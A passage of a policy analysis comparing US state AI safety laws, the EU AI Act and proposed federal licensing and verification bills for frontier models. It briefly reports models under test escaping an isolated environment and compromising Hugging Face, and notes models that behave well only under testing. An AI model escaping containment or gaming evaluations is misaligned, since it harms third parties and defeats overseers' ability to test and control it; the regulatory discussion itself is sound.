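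The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

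Officials who ask for the audit report are also entitled only to a redacted version. The private auditor may therefore know more about a developer than the government that required the audit. The developer may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must describe and justify its redactions. But a state agency can protect secrets too, and it would be simple to let a few named officials read the full report.

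California has taken steps to develop the supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, through two bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405, listed as Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The bill doesn't require any developer to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Its sponsor called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

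SB 813 gives developers one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it isn't conclusive.

Illinois requires audits but keeps no list of approved auditors, so developers could use California's list to choose one. But the Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, which is also the deadline for California's agency to publish its criteria, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

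### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models trained with fewer operations, based on criteria such as their number of users. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

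A developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties are more demanding than SB 53's in that a developer in the EU must reduce the risks whatever its plan contains, whereas a Californian developer must do what its own plan promises.

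The phrase "assess and reduce" is vague. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary. Developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

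That chapter requires signatories to define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and to continue with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must normally give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model by the time they release it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, to the AI Office within five days, whereas the three American states might never hear about such a theft.

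### From notification to recall

Suppose an American company plans a training run that will use 3 × 10^25 operations. The Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, so it may have to do this before training ends. The company can argue that this model poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

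The company then evaluates the model, completes its report and releases the model, without needing a reply from the Commission. Suppose two months later the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, warns the AI Office that the model can help amateurs attack power grids. The Commission can then demand documents and test results from the company and fine it for false or incomplete answers.

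If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. They may request access through the company's API or other technical means, including source code. Refusing access is itself punishable. The Commission therefore has much more power here than CAISI or UK AISI, which need the developer's consent to test a model.

If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. The company might offer to block certain cyber requests and retrain the model, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Where necessary, the Commission can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one faces a fine.

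The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

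A company that hosts its model could obey a recall within hours by cutting off customers in the EU, while continuing to serve everyone else. If it had published the weights, it could take down its own copy and do nothing more. The Act sets no overall deadline for the investigation, so a dangerous model might stay available for months while officials complete each step.

It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers before release. It may know about a model early enough, and the power to restrict a model's availability could be read to cover a release that hasn't happened yet. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that received an order before release would have a serious argument against it in court.

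### The enforcement record so far

California has the longest record, which consists mostly of documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the state's SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect, and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

The most prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself once it reached a high level of cyber capability, and the group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because the wording was ambiguous and it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. No public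 record shows that the attorney general sued, or that a court has found any developer in breach of SB 53.

Nobody outside government can count the incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so they have no enforcement record.

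The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early December there was no public sign that it had used them to fine a developer or order a model off the market. It may have asked developers for information without announcing it, which the Act allows. In January 2026 it had opened an investigation of the social network X over the chatbot Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

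### Does a published safety plan become enforceable?

California's SB 53, at least on paper, requires a large developer to "comply with" its own safety framework and makes failure to do so a violation with a civil penalty. New York's statute has the same two provisions. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. Now the attorney general needs to prove only that the company didn't do what it promised.

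Companies write the promises they are held to. A court can judge whether a developer ran a named test and delayed release if the model scored above a stated level, but it has almost nothing to judge if the framework only commits the developer to "consider appropriate safeguards". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this kind of uncertainty over what a framework requires. Developers' lawyers will have concluded that vague plans are safer, and Anthropic's two documents show that a company can keep its more ambitious policy separate from the one it has to follow.

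Developers can also change the plan. SB 53 gives them 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so a company could weaken a commitment, release a model under the new terms and tell the public afterwards. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would prevent this and still let companies update outdated tests.

Violations are also hard to prove, because the developer holds the evidence and can redact what it publishes. Whistleblowers help, and the Illinois audits should help more, since an auditor must describe any material deviation from the rules. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

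Even a clear breach of SB 53 leads only to a penalty, because the law doesn't authorise the attorney general to stop a release. California's general law on unfair competition allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, and SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so the attorney general might try to use the unfair competition law to seek an injunction over a breach of SB 53. No court has ruled on whether that is allowed.

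So a published plan is enforceable to the extent that it is specific. The EU's approach is less direct but harder to evade. A developer there doesn't automatically commit an offence by breaking its own framework, but if it writes a weak one, it may still breach the Act's separate duty to reduce systemic risk.

### The state laws and the EU Act on the six functions

| Function | US state laws | EU AI Act |
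|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partial. The state gets regular summaries of risks from internal use, but a report on a new model may arrive only on release day. | Strong. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. |
| Access | None for officials. Illinois gives private auditors access to documents. | Strong on paper. The AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. |
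| Standard | Weak. Developers must meet the standards they set for themselves. | Partial. Developers must reduce systemic risk, but those that sign the Code still define what risk is acceptable. |
| Hold | None on safety grounds. | Doubtful before release. |
| Recall | None. | Strong on paper for hosted models; none for copies of published weights. |
| Coverage | Partial. The main duties and penalties reach only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. | Strong for models on the EU market, including open-weight ones; uncertain for models that a developer only uses internally. |

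## How to design a licence for frontier models

Under the EU AI Act, officials who suspect a model is dangerous have to build their case while customers are already using it. A licence avoids this by requiring approval before release, but how much safety it adds and what drawbacks it has depend on how the law is drafted.

### From the first blueprints to the proposals of 2026

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside giving a supervisory authority power to punish breaches. Their standards would require a developer to assess risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether to deploy, and keep watching for new dangers after deployment.

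A year later, *Certified Safe* proposed a procedure for the largest AI projects only. A developer would need approval to start a large training run, and again to deploy the resulting model. The paper anticipated five difficulties, all of which the 2026 proposals still face: preventing unsanctioned deployment, defining when a model is ready, running reliable experiments, screening out safe models early and limiting paperwork.

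Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service), is the most straightforward licence of the three bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and rely on independent verifiers for the testing, according to the article. The other two bills, the SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts, would give the government a power to block releases. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

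Schiff wants a binding rule because of what he called the industry's "collective action problem", MeriTalk reports in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors that don't, and a licence makes them all wait. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, a statute would help mainly by adding what the informal system lacks, such as a published standard and a way to appeal.

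Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval for deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

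Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act borrows from the US system for chartering national banks. She released it as a framework in October but has not introduced it as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its terms.

| | MONITOR Act | Sanders-Casar bill | Jayapal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Releasing an advanced model | Deploying an advanced system, after a pause in development | Operating as an AI company, and releasing a high-risk system |
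| Who decides | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New cabinet department | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new charter authority for the rest |
| Distinctive feature | Independent verifiers do the testing | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Companies must seek reapproval every 10 years |

None of these will pass soon. Bills introduced in 2026 lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, though Sanders plans to reintroduce his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate debate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber that could override a veto. But a review office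 has had bipartisan support before. The Republican Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed one for the Commerce Department in *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Senate, 2024).

### License the company or the model?

A company licence suits problems that affect the whole organisation, such as poor security, weak internal controls or managers who ignore their safety staff. The regulator can examine these once, then recheck them periodically. Jayapal's framework would also make executives certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and require an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

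The drawback is that a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. A 10-year charter covers many generations of models, so holding one is little evidence that the latest model is safe. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a charter over a single fault, because revoking it is so drastic.

Some of the framework's problems come from its drafting. It doesn't define "AI company", and its $1 billion threshold is based on a company's valuation, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Having Congress approve each large company would turn a technical judgement into a vote and invite lobbying. Several provisions, such as the ban on owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, deal with market power. They may be good policy, but a company could comply with all of them and still release an unsafe model.

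Licensing each model separately addresses the dangers of that particular model, but the regulator then has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Developers will delay security fixes if every change needs approval, but if no changes need it, they can get a weak version approved and upgrade it afterwards. A workable rule would let developers make security fixes immediately and require a new review after further large-scale training, the addition of new tools or a specified rise in test scores.

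A legislature that can fund both a company permit and a model licence should use both, because they serve different purposes. The permit would cover security and internal controls, and the licence would depend on the model's test results.

### Training, internal use or release?

Release is the easiest event to define and police, since a company can hardly sell a model to the public in secret. But a licence that applied only at release would not cover earlier testing, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. In July, models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of an isolated environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that Sanders' office cited in support of his bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

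If a government requires permission to train, the regulator must decide before there is a model to examine. It can inspect the company's security, its plan for containing the model and its schedule of tests. If it refuses permission because of what the model might become able to do, it is relying on a forecast and may stop research that would have produced something harmless.

Before a developer trains a model, an AI regulator could at least say which tests the finished model will have to pass. Nuclear licensing shows the risk of leaving the important decision until last. American regulators used to give a utility one permit to build a reactor and decide later whether it could run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion but never operated commercially, after local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission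 (NRC) introduced a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. An AI regulator can't settle as much in advance, because nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists.

Internal use is the hardest trigger to enforce and perhaps the most important, because a developer can use an unreleased model to write code and help design its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a legislative outline by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The outline would require a risk assessment before companies train an advanced model or use it internally, and suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.

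A law that requires a licence for internal use needs an exception for testing, or the developer could never gather the evidence for its application. The requirement could start when the developer first uses a model for anything other than evaluating it. Tests can also go wrong, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so the company permit should set containment rules for them. The regulator would depend on whistleblowers, computing records and inspectors inside the company to detect a breach.

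### What the developer has to show

American drug law requires proof that a drug is safe and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The company runs and pays for the studies, and FDA reviewers can reanalyse the data. There is no equally good experiment for AI models. One patient's response to a drug helps predict another's, but a model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests may comply with the next one because it contains an odd phrase.

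A developer applying for a licence would have to submit results from tests of the model with and without its safeguards, a review of the model's security against theft, and a plan for detecting misuse after release. The developer should also hand over complete test records, since a summary can leave out the runs that went badly.

American law requires companies to register most clinical trials publicly, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide. This practice would be easy to adapt for AI developers, who could file their test plans with the regulator before training ends and explain any tests they later drop.

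The proposals differ on who should do the testing. Jayapal's framework would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in isolated government facilities, whereas MONITOR relies on private verifiers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers both CAISI and private verifiers strong options, but finds the government route more straightforward. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

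Private verifiers can add capacity, but they have a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis and gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees. The regulator could avoid much of this conflict by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

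### The standard for approval

No model would pass a standard of zero risk. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a defined group of patients, but a general-purpose model has no defined group of users, and the people it endangers may never use it. Since 1986, the NRC has aimed to keep a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Engineers could work with this goal only because they had methods for estimating how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody can yet estimate how often frontier models will cause disasters.

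Another option is to ask whether the model adds danger beyond what is already available. This avoids holding back a model when a criminal could use an equally capable one from a competitor. But one mistaken approval, or one reckless release abroad, lowers the standard for every later model.

A more practical standard would state which protections each specified capability requires. For example, a model that can carry out a complete attack on a defended network might need security against well-resourced thieves, checks on customers, and safeguards that withstand expert testers for a set number of hours. The statute could name the dangers and let the regulator update the tests by rule. Setting the number of hours would still require judgement, but developers would know the number before they applied.

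Two accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill describe superintelligence differently. The bill's summary, as quoted by MeriTalk, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that equals people at many office tasks might fall under the first wording but not the second. Because the bill would permanently ban systems that meet the definition, courts would need a much more exact test than either wording provides.

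### The deadline, and what silence means

American drug law has different defaults for testing and sale. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects, but since 1962 it has needed express approval to sell the drug. An AI law could copy this. Developers could begin contained testing, where a mistake is easier to correct, if the regulator did not object within a set period, but they would need express approval to release a model.

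Consent by silence also tempts reviewers to put off the deadline. In 1960 and 1961, under the old 60-day rule, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly judging the application incomplete. Her judgement prevented a disaster, but a scheme that depends on such delays gives developers no real certainty. One AI proposal would let developers release a model if CAISI didn't finish its evaluation in time. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that such a requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

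If a regulator's silence counts as refusal, the regulator can delay a licence indefinitely without having to justify a decision. Deadlines help, but they may also lead to hurried approvals. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, in return for target dates of about ten months for a standard application. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

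A reasonable compromise would give the regulator 30 days to decide on a release, with one 30-day extension if it explains in writing what it still needs to test. If the regulator missed the final deadline, the model would stay off the general market, but the developer could ask a judge to order a decision within days. In the United States, the rules on prior restraint may require more protection for the developer.

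### Conditions, revocation, appeals and penalties

A regulator that can only approve or reject a model will face pressure to approve it. Being able to attach conditions to a licence gives it other options. It could approve a model for vetted security firms first, require the developer to monitor certain uses, or allow the developer to offer the model through its own servers but not to publish the weights.

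Drug approval also shows why regulators need the power to revoke a licence. The painkiller Vioxx passed FDA review in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. But officials are often reluctant to shut down something that people already depend on. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to close it for inspection. They then let it run until February 2002, after which workers found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that staff had made the decision largely to limit the owner's costs.

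An AI law could reduce this temptation by listing events that suspend a licence automatically, such as theft of the weights or an unauthorised attack by the model on an outside system. The developer would get a hearing within a few days. Unless the danger is immediate, business customers should get advance notice, so that a hospital or bank doesn't lose a system overnight.

Developers who are refused a licence need a quick way to appeal, first to technical experts who took no part in the decision and then to a court. If only developers can appeal, the regulator risks a lawsuit only when it is cautious, which puts pressure on it to approve models. Letting another agency, such as the one responsible for cybersecurity, challenge approvals would partly offset that pressure.

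Penalties have to exceed what a developer could gain by releasing early. The Sanders-Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve the company. These penalties might deter a deliberate violation, but a prosecutor would be unlikely to use them over a late form or a disputed test. Dissolving a frontier developer would also leave it unclear who would guard its model weights. Fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and personal liability for executives who lie to the regulator or order an unlicensed release, would cover more of the likely offences.

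### What China requires before launch

China has the closest working example of approval before release. Its Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). Legally, this is a filing, but in practice providers wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before launching.

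A technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions and samples the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The first risk listed is content that violates "core socialist values".

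By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's filing process, which shows that a government can review launches on a large scale using numerical pass marks. But a model could pass this review and still be excellent at breaking into networks. The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover models that a developer uses internally or weights that it publishes only for users abroad.

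Carvao notes that China's review is tied to information control and state supervision, and warns the United States against copying it. An American licence could avoid such control by limiting the reviewer to named physical and cyber dangers and giving it no power over a model's opinions. The two-sided pass mark is still a good idea, because a regulator that measures only harmful answers will push developers towards models that are less useful to everyone.

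### When are mistaken holds worth it?

A regulator might receive licence applications for 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. If its test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and it holds every flagged model, it will on average hold 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and miss 0.5 dangerous models. Of the 14 models held, 9.5 are safe, so about 68% of the holds are mistaken, even though the test classifies 90% of models correctly.

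The share of mistaken holds depends heavily on how many dangerous models are in the pool:

| Dangerous models per 100 | Caught | Missed | Safe models held | Share of holds that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 31% |

A licence that covers thousands of ordinary models would mostly stop harmless ones, which is a good reason to limit it to the few models most likely to be dangerous.

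Whether 68% is too high depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, the test flags an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. Holding them all pays off if the average harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.1 times the cost of holding a safe one (9.5 divided by 4.5). That ratio leaves out the review itself, which delays all 100 models. If a mistaken hold costs $200 million and an ordinary review costs $10 million in delay and staff time, the total is $2.9 billion. The licence then breaks even if each dangerous model it catches would have caused about $640 million of harm on average.

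That figure is an average over all possible outcomes. If a model has a 50% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion and the licence is worth its cost. If the chance is only 10%, the expected harm falls to $200 million and the licence is not worth it. The cost is therefore easiest to justify for models that could cause mass deaths or that nobody can withdraw after release, and hardest for models whose likely harms are modest and reversible.

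A second test reduces the number of safe models held by mistake. If the regulator retests the 14 flagged models using a different method with the same error rates, it will hold only about 5, of which about 1 is safe. But it may also release dangerous models that the first test caught, which raises the expected number missed from 0.5 to 0.95. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which they won't if a model has learned to behave well under any test. Nobody knows the error rates for frontier models, so a regulator should measure them by planting known faults in test models and counting how many its testers find.

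### Delay, entry, capture and foreign rivals

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, fears that review before release would make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao reports. Experience with nuclear licensing partly supports him. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, applied for certification of its design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. AI developers would release several generations of models in that time. Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. AIDS activists made this case to the FDA in the 1980s, and the agency responded by creating faster routes for promising drugs.

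But reviews could take weeks rather than years. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that they should take "a few days or a few weeks", and developers sometimes accept such delays voluntarily. According to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A leading developer can evidently survive a wait of that length, though a smaller one might not.

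Licences also favour companies that already have lawyers, testing teams and a product on sale. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a new-drug application with clinical data, although it can waive the fee for a small company's first one. A similar fee would matter little to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but waiting for approval would be a bigger burden. A high threshold for requiring a licence and free government testing for first-time applicants would help newer and smaller companies. Jayapal's framework instead requires even small AI companies to hold a charter.

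Another danger is that the regulator comes to serve the companies it licenses. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because those roles conflicted. Separating them didn't end the problem, as Davis-Besse showed. A congressional investigation also criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen before approving the company's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, against the advice of the FDA's own outside experts.

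The risk of capture is greater in AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a regulator with "industry input", modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to the *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Industry input helps a regulator understand the technology, but company representatives shouldn't vote on a competitor's licence. Capture would also be harder if the regulator published its reasons for each decision, limited staff moves between itself and the companies, and charged fees that didn't depend on approval.

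AP reported that Trump opposes anything that might hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition. How far a licence would set a country back against its rivals depends largely on what triggers it. If it applies only at release, researchers can keep working during the review, and the country loses some weeks of sales and use. If it applies to training or internal use, it slows the research itself, and a rival government may not slow down in return. A licence can bind a foreign company that sells in the country, so domestic developers don't have to compete at home against unlicensed products, but it can't stop that company from advancing abroad. Supporters of a training licence therefore need either an international agreement or good evidence that their own developers are far enough ahead to keep their lead despite the delay.

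### Scores for a well-designed licence

These scores apply to a system with a company permit and a model licence. The permit covers training and internal testing. A developer needs the model licence before using the model for real work and again before releasing it.

| Function | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Strong | The developer has to apply before a large training run, so the government learns of the model before it exists. |
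| Access | Strong | The regulator can refuse an application if the developer withholds the model or its test records. It can't compel candour about weak points. |
| Standard | Partial | The law can require published thresholds, but the science behind them is immature and the tests' error rates are unknown. |
| Hold | Strong | Release stays unlawful until the regulator approves it, even if the review is late. |
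| Recall | Strong for hosted models; none for published weights | The regulator can suspend a licence. For open weights, its only real chance is to refuse publication. |
| Coverage | Partial | The licence binds every developer above the threshold that trains or sells in the country. Secret internal use is hard to detect, and weights published abroad escape it. |

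## How to require tests and keep a power to block

Several frontier AI bills in Congress would require developers to let outsiders examine their models, but would not require a licence to release them. A developer could release a model unless the government acted in time to stop it, so officials would not have to approve every harmless model. To stop a dangerous one, someone must discover the danger before release, and an official must have the power to act in the days that remain. Most of the 2026 proposals adequately provide for only one of the two.

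### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes compulsory tests but no power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology reproduced the text in a critical commentary with the same title.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and skills. It would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer could reject the advice and release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would also allow release after a missed deadline.

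Few companies would want to announce that they had ignored a government warning, and OpenAI's plan would leave them liable for severe harm. These pressures may be enough for ordinary faults, which developers have often fixed without a legal duty. But a lawsuit can't undo an attack that kills thousands of people. The Institute suggests that Congress could give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of allowing the model to be released automatically.

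A separate bill to create an AI Safety Board provided for 45 days of access to a model, compared with a maximum of 30 days in the June executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining early tests with a power to stop a model, though it is only an outline so far. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released it on 19 November. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require a review before a developer uses a new model internally. It also includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,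 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Crowell & Moring note that Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead the testing.

Even a review before internal use might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. But a government evaluator working on site at the company could have learned of it quickly and asked to see the logs. Evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff may come to share its assumptions, so the government would need to rotate them.

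Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would apply only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027, those duties would begin in October 2028. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write tests. Incident reports and emergency orders require fewer staff, so Congress could make those provisions take effect immediately.

### Private verifiers approved by the government

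Other bills leave most of the examining to private firms. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, set out this approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, the government licenses private bodies that write safety standards and audit the developers that choose to join. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its AI models. A private body that overlooks breaches can lose its licence.

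The case for private verifiers is that governments struggle to hire specialists and are slow to rewrite rules, while competing verifiers can try different methods. Verifiers also give politicians less influence over test results, which seems more valuable now that a judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, changes Ball's bargain. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would protect the verifier from lawsuits instead of the developer. An injured person could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade firms to take on work that insurers would be reluctant to cover,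 but the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

To obtain a licence, a verifier submits a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the under secretary must find every part adequate. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier has verified prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to report problems. Their reports go to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials can read them unredacted, unlike the audits in Illinois.

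The verifier has to judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible aim but a poor test, because two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a very useful model could pass while carrying more risk than a less useful one.

The bill has two larger gaps. A verifier must report at least every six months, but the bill doesn't require it to test each model before release, so a new model could go on sale between reports. And if the verifier finds a weakness that doesn't threaten imminent catastrophe, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, but the bill sets no penalty for doing too little. The under secretary could close both gaps by regulation, but later regulations could reopen them.

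The verification duty also covers few companies. It applies only to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that spends heavily on a powerful model but has little revenue would be exempt. The under secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them, which will become a problem if dangerous models get cheaper to train.

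The Institute for Security and Technology's case for government testing depends on there being few frontier developers. It contrasts them with cloud services, which are too numerous for officials to check, so the US government uses private assessors. The Institute concedes that the number of models and internal deployments could grow, which would justify using both government testers and private assessors.

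Anthropic's draft bill relies on private evaluators but doesn't require them to be licensed. They would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own competence, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, Congress would have to pass another law, because the department could never set standards for them.

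### Who can stop a model, and on what proof

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft define a catastrophe by similar numbers but differ on who must be convinced before a model is stopped.

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by order | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
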